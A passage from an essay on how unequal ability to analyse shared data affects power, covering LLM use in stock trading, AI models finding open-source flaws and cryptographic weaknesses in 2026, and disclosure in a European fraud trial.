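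In September 2026 a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Until a new treaty restricts this, the United States and Russia may each encrypt everything their missiles broadcast.

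## Stock markets: the same company disclosures, unequal readers

Unlike arms-control records, which only a few governments share, company disclosures under stock-market rules are open to everyone. In the United States, a company that discusses its quarterly results with investors on a conference call must make the call available to the public in real time, so a retired teacher can hear it at the same moment as a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund, mostly for institutions and the wealthy). *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that a call often lasts 40 minutes to an hour and that its transcript averages about 7,000 words.

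Hedge funds also buy data that the teacher never sees, and they trade faster, so the best evidence on unequal analysis comes from studies limited to public calls, filings and headlines. Trading on this material is mostly a competition for positional advantage, because understanding a report earns money only until the price reflects it. Trading also leaves a record of prices and transactions, so researchers can put a money value on an analytic gap, which nobody can do for a seismic signal.

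### How an announcement can widen the gap

In 1994 the economists Oliver Kim and Robert Verrecchia modelled how a public announcement could make traders less equal, even though it tells everyone something that only insiders knew. In their model, skilled traders can use the announcement to judge the company's performance better than others can. Until it comes out, they have nothing to apply their skill to.

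The effect should appear in the bid-ask spread, the difference between the price at which dealers sell a share and the lower price at which they buy it. In a simplified example, a share will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110, with equal chances. Before the company publishes its report, nobody knows which, so a dealer who only wants to break even can both buy and sell at $100. Once the report is out, one trader in ten can work out the true value from it. The dealer can't, and the other traders buy or sell at random.

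If the share is worth $110, all the skilled traders buy and so do half of the others, which makes 55 percent of the orders purchases. If it is worth $90, only 45 percent are. Each purchase is therefore weak evidence that the share is worth $110, and the dealer has to charge buyers

0.55 × $110 + 0.45 × $90 = $101

By the same reasoning, the dealer pays sellers only $99, so the report has raised the spread from zero to $2. A skilled trader makes $9 on each trade, for example by paying $101 for a share worth $110. Everyone else loses an average of $1 per trade. But if the dealer could read the report too, she would move the price to $90 or $110, and the spread would disappear.

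In a 2014 study, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White used spreads to examine an American rule that was supposed to help small investors. From 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, required companies, starting with the largest, to tag the figures in their financial reports so that software could read them. The researchers compared spreads around annual reports with those of the year before, both for companies that had started tagging and for companies that had not. Spreads widened for the companies that had started.

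A likely reason is that professional investors already had software that could use the tags, while most small investors did not. By contrast, the weaker observer in the two-coin example already had a tool that could use the extra column. The study covers the rule's early days, so it can't show that the effect lasted. The first companies to tag were also much larger than the rest, so the effect may have been different for small companies.

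### The same headlines, weaker and stronger models

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, compared 12 language models on the same news. A later version of the paper covers about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The training data of the GPT-4 version they used ended in September 2021, so it did not include the share price movements being predicted. They asked the models whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, then simulated buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad news.

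A December 2023 headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big stock buyback. A data vendor's software scored this as good news for Humana. GPT-4 classified it as bad news, because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance to sell their shares to a buyer at a premium.

Lopez-Lira and Tang compared the models by Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return (usually after subtracting the return on a safe investment) by how much the return varies. GPT-4's readings of overnight news gave a ratio of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and 1.26 for a smaller model, DistilBART-MNLI. Most of the basic models had negative ratios. The researchers' theory includes a threshold of ability below which a model can't make money, but above the most basic models, the ratio seems to rise gradually with ability. The basic models' low ratios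 may also be partly due to the method, since these models could not follow instructions and needed a different kind of prompt.

The stronger model's lead depended on the type of news, just as extra capacity helped with only some of the cellular automata data. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 at predicting how prices drifted after the first reaction by 0.138 percentage points for share dealing by company insiders and by 0.204 points for appearances at healthcare conferences. Earnings reports and clinical-trial results left little drift to predict because the market reacted to them quickly.

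Most of what GPT-4 predicted correctly was impossible to trade on. For overnight news, its portfolio got the direction of the first price move right on 93 percent of days, but that move was over by the time the market opened. A portfolio bought at the opening price made money on 58 percent of days and earned an average of 0.34 percent a day before trading costs. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Growing use of language models is one plausible cause, but the market also changed in other ways during those years.

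By 2026, trading on models' readings of news about large companies may no longer have been profitable. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested models on news about large American companies in the S&P 500 index. They fixed their analysis in advance and looked at the results for January to July 2026 only once. The readings of three commercial models correlated weakly, at about 0.075, with the price move between the previous close and the opening, and almost not at all with the move after the opening. No preregistered strategy survived trading costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried.

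These models return probabilities instead of text, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for the strongest language models. It also doesn't cover small companies, where Lopez-Lira and Tang found the most drift.

### Which funds made money from it

In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at what real funds earned, whereas simulated strategies show what a reader could earn. Hedge funds are secretive, so the researchers first had to work out which funds used AI. They started from the lists of shareholdings that large investment companies file every quarter. They had ChatGPT answer 14 questions about each earnings call, such as whether the company expected its employment to change, and scored each answer from −1 to 1.

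A hedge fund company's "GenAI Reliance" in a given quarter is how much more of the variation in its trades can be explained when ChatGPT's scores are added to five ordinary financial variables. If the financial variables alone explain 20 percent of the variation and the two sets together explain 46 percent, reliance is 0.26, which is the average in the sample.

Sheng and colleagues estimate that 21 percent of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60 percent in 2024, after allowing for false positives. A fund could score highly on their measure without using ChatGPT if its analysts reached the same conclusions on their own. But a strict statistical test flagged only about 3 percent of funds as users before 2021, and coincidental agreement is unlikely to have risen so much just as ChatGPT became available. The researchers also surveyed 33 of the funds, and their answers were consistent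 with the measure.

After the tools arrived, hedge funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on them earned 2 to 4 percent a year more, adjusted for risk, than funds at the 25th percentile. The gain came from larger, older and more active funds, while small, young and passive ones got no significant benefit. The gain also depended heavily on skilled staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in reliance went with an extra return of 0.25 percent a quarter at most funds, but 1.32 percent at funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT came out.

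For investment companies without hedge funds, raw returns fell as they relied more on AI, though there was weak evidence of a gain on one risk-adjusted measure. Hedge funds face fewer restrictions on how they invest, so skill may not explain all of the difference between the two groups. The funds that adopted AI may also have been improving in other ways at the same time.

The study also tested Kim and Verrecchia's prediction. In 2022, spreads were wider on shares that AI-reliant hedge funds traded heavily, and the effect was seven times as large on days with earnings announcements as on other days. By 2024, when most hedge funds used the tools, the researchers found no significant widening on announcement days. This fits the dealer example if only a few traders could read disclosures skillfully at first, and later enough could do so that prices reflected their analysis almost at once.

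An earlier generation of AI funds lost its lead. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, tracked the returns of hedge funds that used AI to choose their trades. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month from 2005 until 2017. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for the early adopters.

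Most of the period predates ChatGPT, and many of the funds bet on broad economic trends instead of single companies. So the lead that disappeared probably didn't come mainly from reading company disclosures. Its disappearance still shows that having a tool early doesn't guarantee lasting profit.

### Small investors with the same tool

Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou studied whether ChatGPT helped retail investors, who are individuals trading for themselves. They had ChatGPT rate how positive each earnings call was, then compared the ratings with the trades of retail investors and of short sellers, professionals who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. According to an abstract in Renmin Business School's *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025), short sellers already traded in line with the ratings before ChatGPT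 came out, while retail investors did not. After the release, retail investors' trades moved closer to the ratings and short sellers' trades moved further from them.

ChatGPT's outages help show that the tool caused the change among retail investors. Martin told Koziatek that during outages the agreement between retail trades and the ratings "almost went away". If retail investors had become better at reading calls on their own, an outage would have made no difference.

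The ratings predicted returns about as well after ChatGPT's release as before, so retail investors were moving towards a useful signal. Their agreement with the ratings doesn't show whether they made money, because that depends on the prices they paid. Short sellers may have retreated because the signal became less profitable as more people followed it, or because they had moved on to better tools, as Andrejevic's argument about sorters would predict. Martin thinks the gap could widen or narrow from here.

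An experiment by Alex Kim, David Kim, Maximilian Muhn, Valeri Nikolaev and Eric So tested understanding more directly. Muhn's registered plan, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (2024), was to divide 1,800 people at random into three groups. One would get raw transcripts of earnings calls, another AI summaries written for experts, and the third AI summaries written for beginners. Participants judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether a company's earnings would rise the next year. The researchers converted each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and compared it with what happened. An answer of 3 becomes 0.8, so it is off by 0.2 if earnings rose and by 0.8 if they didn't.

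LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that, compared with raw transcripts, summaries suited to the reader's level improved accuracy by 18 percent for sophisticated participants and 7 percent for unsophisticated ones. Both groups understood more, but the gap between them grew. The participants were not competing, since one participant's good forecast took nothing away from another's.

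A survey of 2,175 retail investors suggests why more sophisticated investors might gain more from generative AI. In Blankespoor, Croom and Grant's *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (2024), 47 percent of respondents had used it for investing. Those with more financial education used it for harder tasks, such as comparing companies, and on more kinds of documents, including earnings call transcripts. The sample came from an online survey site and a brokerage app, so it probably overstates how many people use AI. Practice may help less sophisticated investors catch up. Xitong Li of HEC Paris, a business school, says that "AI does not remove differences in user capability" but that its earlier answers may teach people what to ask next.

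People who simply ask a chatbot which stocks to buy may gain little. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that models could beat the market under some conditions, but recommendations from simple conversational prompts were only slightly more accurate than chance. Inexperienced investors may also fail to notice when a model gets a figure wrong. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock picks from several models, which mostly recommended companies getting a lot of media attention. The resulting portfolios were poorly diversified and earned no statistically significant abnormal return.

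### When everyone asks the same model

A shared tool can also lead its users to make the same mistakes. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During outages, retail trading volume fell 5.6 percent and signs of disagreement among investors increased. Shares also moved together less. A single common pattern normally explained 20.8 percent of the variation in returns within an industry, but only 14.1 percent during outages.

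Investors traded alike, which He attributes to overreaction rather than to everyone reaching the same correct conclusion. When ChatGPT was working and retail investors were mostly selling, prices tended to fall for some minutes and then recover over the following days. Some of these estimates are only weakly significant, and He had no records of what individual investors asked or traded. Spreads were 2.5 percent narrower during ChatGPT outages, which suggests the tool made trading slightly more expensive.

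Other researchers see more benefit. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who also used outages, found that trading fell most in companies with recent news. That would make sense if people were using ChatGPT to understand the news. In the University at Buffalo School of Management article *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, Aghbabali, Chung and Huh report that after ChatGPT's release, trading costs fell for companies whose filings an AI system can interpret especially well. Signs that some traders knew more than others also decreased. But retail orders became more one-sided, which fits He's finding that people traded more alike.

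The disagreement over trading costs may come partly from the type of company. Aghbabali and colleagues found their effect where filings were long and detailed, and He found less overreaction for companies with many recent announcements. A model can provide more than general opinion when it has a lot of text about a company to process.

Where people use the tool seems to matter too. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares Seeking Alpha, where editors review investment articles before publication, with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum without such review. On Seeking Alpha, the tone of articles that were probably AI-written predicted returns, and retail investors' trades became better informed after these articles appeared. On WallStreetBets, heavy trading, high volatility and extreme price jumps followed AI-written posts. The two sites attract very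 different people, so editing can't explain the whole difference, but it could plausibly compensate for readers' inability to check an analysis themselves.

Professional investors use AI summaries as well. A survey covered in Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026) found that 46 percent of institutional investors had become more likely to skip earnings calls and read an AI summary instead. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) argues that AI systems with similar designs and training data will produce similar trading signals, which erodes the signals' profitability. So far, hedge funds that let AI choose their trades don't seem to have this problem. NBER reports an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of pairs of these funds, compared with 0.124 for other funds.

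This difference is a problem for Brin's hope that weaker parties can keep up by pooling their efforts. When thousands of small investors read disclosures separately, they make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. If they all ask one chatbot, they may each read better than before but all end up with the same reading, while funds that build their own systems continue to have distinct readings.

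### Gaps in understanding and gaps in profit

Much of the apparent conflict between these results disappears once it is clear what each group of researchers measured, and when.

| Evidence | What the researchers measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kim, Muhn, Nikolaev and So | Understanding: accuracy of earnings forecasts | One experiment | Both groups improved, and the gap widened |
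| Chang, Dong, Martin and Zhou | Trades: agreement with AI ratings | Before and after ChatGPT's release | Retail investors moved closer to the ratings, short sellers further away |
| Sheng and colleagues | Profit: returns of real funds | 2016 to 2024 | AI-reliant hedge funds pulled ahead after 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues | Profit: returns of real funds | 2005 to 2024 | The lead of AI funds disappeared after 2017 |
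| Lopez-Lira and Tang | Profit: a simulated strategy | October 2021 to May 2024 | The return shrank each year |

A gap in profit can close while the gap in understanding stays open. The dealer example shows how. If the share of traders who can read the report grows from 10 to 60 percent, the dealer has to charge buyers

0.8 × $110 + 0.2 × $90 = $106

As the tool spreads, each skilled trader's profit falls from $9 to $4, so a study of fund returns would find a shrinking advantage. But the average loss of those who still can't read the report grows from $1 to $6 per trade. Their losses shrink only when dealers can read the report as well. Until then, people who learn to use the tool still gain from it.

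ChatGPT brought retail investors closer to a kind of analysis that professionals could already do, but more skilled users benefited more from the same tool, both in the experiment and at the hedge funds. The profit from any one method probably lasts a few years at most, and the 2026 test found no profit left in large companies' shares by the time the market opened. Nobody has yet tracked retail investors' profits for long enough to know whether they have narrowed the gap with professionals overall.

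### What trading can show about surveillance

Stock markets don't meet the test for one-sided surveillance, because investors use the shared disclosures to learn about companies, not about one another. The stronger reader gains money at the weaker one's expense but learns nothing about who is on the other side of the trade.

Funds' analytic advantages fade in large part because a fund can profit from a finding only by trading on it, and its trades move the price, which gradually reveals the finding to everyone. A police force that infers something about a citizen from public records can act on it without telling anyone, and competitors have no reason to erode its advantage. The decline in trading profits is therefore poor evidence that analytic gaps between states and citizens will close by themselves.

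Small investors can also avoid trading against better analysts more easily than people can opt out of public records. An investor who buys a broad fund and holds it for decades rarely pays the spread and doesn't need to read any disclosures.

Two findings do apply to surveillance. Dehkordi and colleagues removed company names, people and dates from their news items and asked the models to pick the right company out of four in the same sector. The commercial models were correct in 62 to 74 percent of cases, against a baseline of 28 percent, while an open-weight model was correct in only 32 percent. The models' training data contained a great deal about these companies, so removing the names did not hide them. The anonymised interviews with scientists had a similar weakness.

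The other is Sheng and colleagues' own method. Hedge funds must publish their holdings, but most of them surely never meant to reveal how they make decisions. By comparing those filings with public transcripts, four professors with a ChatGPT account and access to financial databases could estimate how far each fund's trades followed an AI model's readings. The funds they studied were rich and well staffed.

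## Open-source code and encrypted messages: visible to all, broken by few

Better analysis of shared data can give a party access to data that nobody meant to share, so a gap in analysis becomes a gap in collection. Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and a party that finds a serious flaw in it may be able to get into computers that run it. Many parties can also record encrypted messages, and one that works out how to decrypt them can read what the senders wrote. By contrast, an investor who reads company filings better than other investors can profit at their expense but can't read their private papers.

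### The many-eyes argument

Open-source developers have long argued that public code is safer because so many people can inspect it. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay from the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that any flaw will be obvious to someone if enough people look. Only one person has to find the flaw, since everyone can then use the corrected code. Brin has much the same hope for citizens watching cameras.

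The argument depends on people actually reading the code and not all overlooking the same things. If 1,000 programmers independently read a flawed passage and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

In 2026, AI models found many flaws that had survived public inspection. In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at finding flaws to a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, the company and about 50 partner organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Partners also searched their own private code, so this total doesn't measure how well public inspection works.

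A scan of open-source projects is a better test. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that Claude Mythos flagged 23,019 potential flaws, including an estimated 6,202 of high or critical severity. Some of these were probably false alarms. But even if only 3,000 of the serious ones were real, and one flaw in 23,000 survived inspection, programmers would have originally written about 70 million serious flaws into these projects, which is hard to believe.

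Pixelmind AI's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Turns an Unreleased Claude Mythos Loose on Open Source* reports a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Either very few people had read that code closely since about 1999, or those who did tended to miss the flaw.

Openness did help in one way, since Anthropic could scan public projects without waiting for their owners to hand over the code, but anyone else with a good model could do the same. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google believed attackers had used AI to find an unknown flaw in a popular open-source system by May 2026. Google inferred this from signs in the attackers' code, such as a made-up severity rating. The attack failed, and Google told the vendor about the flaw.

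### A head start for defenders

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before other people had an equally capable model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the partners. Anthropic gave the partners $100 million in credits for the model, which is priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software.

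Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in June, after working with the US government and others, the company admitted about 150 more organisations on conditions it set. OpenAI later took a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

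A head start like this gives the partners a tool that others lack, so it makes analytic capacity less equal for a while. It is still an offset because it reduces the effect of the gap on power. An attacker can use a flaw only on computers that still have it, so a fix protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of Mythos.

But the fixes have to arrive before the head start ends. Anthropic says progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. If open-source maintainers could together confirm and repair 100 serious flaws a week, the 6,202 in the scan would take them about 62 weeks. Users would still have to install the new versions, and those who delay may be in more danger than before, because a published fix draws attackers' attention to the flaw.

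The head start was probably much shorter than 62 weeks. If open-weight models lagged by the six to seven months that Barry reports for cybersecurity, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. By then, maintainers working at the assumed rate would have fixed fewer than half of the flaws. However, this date is extrapolated from test scores, not from repeating the scan with an open model.

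Governments and companies gave similar warnings without precise dates. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June statement from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months." In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter called this period "the defenders' window". Some signatories sell AI tools for defence, so they had a commercial interest in urgency.

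### Who gets early access

The choice of partners also matters. The credits averaged $2 million for each initial partner, while all the open-source organisations together got $4 million in donations. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software in the evenings can't hire people to handle many flaw reports, as a large company can. The comparison may overstate the imbalance, because the Linux Foundation was also a partner and the model can help write fixes.

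mythos.one, a personal website, counts about 200 partners in more than 15 countries. A hospital in some other country benefits when a partner fixes software that they both use, but there may be nobody checking the programs that only local hospitals run. Willison, an independent developer, thought the danger might justify a huge investment of time and money, but described the decision not to release the model as bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners".

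Anthropic keeps a lot of power under this arrangement. It decides who joins and on what terms, and it knows about unfixed flaws in software that its rivals and many governments run. Maintainers can check a reported flaw far more easily than they could have found it, but they have no way to tell whether a laboratory has reported everything it found. Anthropic has good commercial reasons to be honest, since its partners would stop trusting it if it were caught hoarding flaws even once.

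The US government also quietly exercises some control over such models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

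### Public keys and recorded traffic

In RSA, a widely used encryption system, the recipient picks two large secret primes, multiplies them and publishes the product as part of a public key. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. A product as small as 8051 takes minutes to factor by hand, but the product in a typical key is 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits.

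Many parties can also copy the messages. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, traces how data travel from a Wi-Fi network to an internet provider, across international cables and through other networks and routers. Someone at any of these points can record the data. That person then has the encrypted message, the public key and the published encryption method, and lacks only the result of a calculation. The intercepted messages in Xu and colleagues' example were of this kind.

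Access to the traffic is unequal, since a state that taps an undersea cable can record far more than a citizen in a café can. But states that tap the same cable have the same raw data, as do the companies that carry it.

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit (270-digit) public challenge number. This was the second such record in 16 days, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the result to coordinated computing capacity, not a new algorithm.

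By the standard estimate for the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. A very rich party could therefore probably break a 1,024-bit key by spending enough money. A 2,048-bit key should be safe unless somebody has a much better method or a large quantum computer, which could factor numbers far faster than ordinary computers but which nobody has built yet.

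### The findings of late 2026

AI models had started to improve the methods too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It also described a better attack on a version of AES, a very widely used cipher, with fewer scrambling steps than the real one. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought AI had become good at this at almost the best possible time, because engineers were moving from RSA to newer systems and could test the candidates before adopting them.

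In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, an outdated standard. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that one makes signatures easier to forge and the other makes keys easier to factor. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

Later that month, rumours spread that a laboratory also had secret results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. The review was difficult because nobody could prove that no laboratory had this ability, although a laboratory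 that had it could easily prove so by factoring a number somebody else had chosen.

On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". In principle, anyone could have found them without secret data.

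The companies did not name the affected systems. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the findings did not affect the government's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, distinguishes these private findings from papers Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematics behind many post-quantum systems. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judged that the attack proposed in those papers would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use today.

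Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the private findings are. VandeHei reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that refers to 2,048-bit RSA, their methods must need far less computation than the published method, which is infeasible even with all the hardware now in existence.

Official descriptions of the danger also seemed to differ. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) contrasts a joint notice, in which three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, with the NSA's own warning of "a significant threat". The two are probably compatible, because NSA (2026) used that phrase for the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computing, and a significant threat need not be immediate.

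### The dispute over research and disclosure

The NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' joint statement announced no pause, but *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had held off since October, Google had nearly stopped in November and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

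VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing such research. She accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Slowing legitimate research, in her view, would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

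The value of a pause depends largely on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. If a rival is a month behind, a pause delays knowledge that defenders need and gains them almost nothing. If the rival is three years behind and could catch up only through theft, a pause might protect everyone while they change their systems. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives some support to Goldwasser's view. But both are American companies with far more computing power than most, and they did not say they had found the same weaknesses.

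Withholding details is less disputed. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, also argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But without those details, a bank or a foreign government can't work out which of its systems are vulnerable and has to take the word of two companies and the NSA.

According to Faisal, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive codebreaking research and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Early notice would help the NSA warn the operators of vulnerable systems and read foreign communications. Either use alone would be a reason to ask for a first look, so we can infer little from the request about which one the NSA has in mind.

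### Many recordings, one reader

Suppose that five governments have each recorded the same encrypted traffic for ten years. None of them can decrypt it, so they learn little more than who contacted whom, and when. Then one government finds a way to decrypt it and can read ten years of messages, including those of the other four governments and their citizens. The other four have the same files but still can't read them. This would easily meet the test for one-sided surveillance. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

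The other four governments might never find out, because decrypting stored files can be done entirely on one's own machines. By contrast, a hedge fund's trades move prices, and an attacker who uses a software flaw has to enter somebody else's computer, where the owner may notice. Without any hint that a decryption method exists, the other governments would have no particular reason to look for it or to change their own systems.

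Computing power could still limit how much the successful government reads. If breaking a key cost $1 million, a budget of $1 billion would be enough for 1,000 keys. Many services now use a new key for every connection, so the government would have to choose its targets, perhaps foreign ministries and arms companies. At $1 a key, the same budget would be enough for a billion keys and could cover much of a population. Even after the other governments learned the method, the one with the most computing power could read the most.

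The main way to offset unequal analytic capacity is to replace the vulnerable cryptography. A small state can do this without matching the NSA's mathematicians, because it can adopt the same published standards as everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish the switch in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Some devices will take much longer because, according to the NSA, their built-in cryptography may be difficult or impossible to update. The new algorithms might also fail one day, so Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, emphasises the ability to swap one for another.

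A head start helps defenders less with encrypted messages than with software flaws. New encryption protects only the messages people send after they adopt it, and nobody can recall the copies others have already made of earlier ones. If a diplomat sent a message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2050, changing the embassy's encryption in 2027 won't protect it.

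## Criminal trials: when the defence gets the files but not the search tools

In a criminal trial, the side better able to analyse the evidence has duties to the other side, whereas a government that learns to decrypt recorded traffic owes nothing to the governments whose messages it can now read. European courts enforce equality of arms, the principle that each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case without a serious disadvantage against the other. This principle is part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also entitles defendants to "adequate time and facilities" to prepare. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that the prosecution may not withhold evidence that favours the defendant.

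Digital evidence makes both rules harder to apply. According to the UK Home Office press release *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the average fraud case now has over four million documents. Even if both sides hold all of them, the prosecution may be the only one with the staff and software to search them.

Criminal trials don't involve mutual transparency, even when both sides can read the whole file, because the documents are about the defendant and the people around him, not the prosecutors. But judges have had to decide how much help the side with less analytic capacity should get, so trials are a good place to look for ways to offset that disadvantage.

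### Einarsson: 20 million e-mails and one search program

*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2019, arose from the 2008 collapse of Kaupþing, one of Iceland's largest banks. Shortly before the collapse, the bank announced that a Qatari sheikh's company had bought 5 percent of its shares. The bank had lent the whole purchase price. Icelandic courts convicted three senior bankers and a large shareholder of market manipulation, and also convicted the bankers of breach of trust.

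The prosecutor's office had seized data that included about 20 million e-mails. Investigators ran keyword searches with a program called Clearwell and put the results, about 776,000 documents, into three folders. They then searched and read through the folders, marked some documents as relevant, and submitted about 6,300 pages to the trial court.

The defence received those pages and a list of the other documents marked as relevant, which it could read at the prosecutor's office. The defendants could also see their own e-mails, but they could not search the full collection or the three folders. When they asked for a list of the documents in the folders that matched 15 search terms, the trial court refused because no such list existed and the prosecution had no duty to create one.

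Six of the seven judges in Strasbourg found that this had not made the trial unfair. They accepted that prosecutors may sift a vast amount of unprocessed material, although the defence should in principle have a say in the criteria. But the defendants had not named any issue that more searches might clarify, and the judges did not think a "fishing expedition" through the full collection would have been justified. They added that the prosecution did not know what the unsearched data contained either, so to that extent it had no advantage over the defence.

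This last argument fails to distinguish what a party has found from what it is able to find. Neither side had read the unsearched e-mails, but only the prosecution could query them during the investigation whenever a new question came up.

The judges were more critical about the three folders. Prosecutors alone had decided what to leave out, and further searches seemed technically simple. The defence should in principle have been able to search the folders for helpful evidence, or have someone else do so. The defendants lost on this point too, mainly because they had never asked a court to order new searches.

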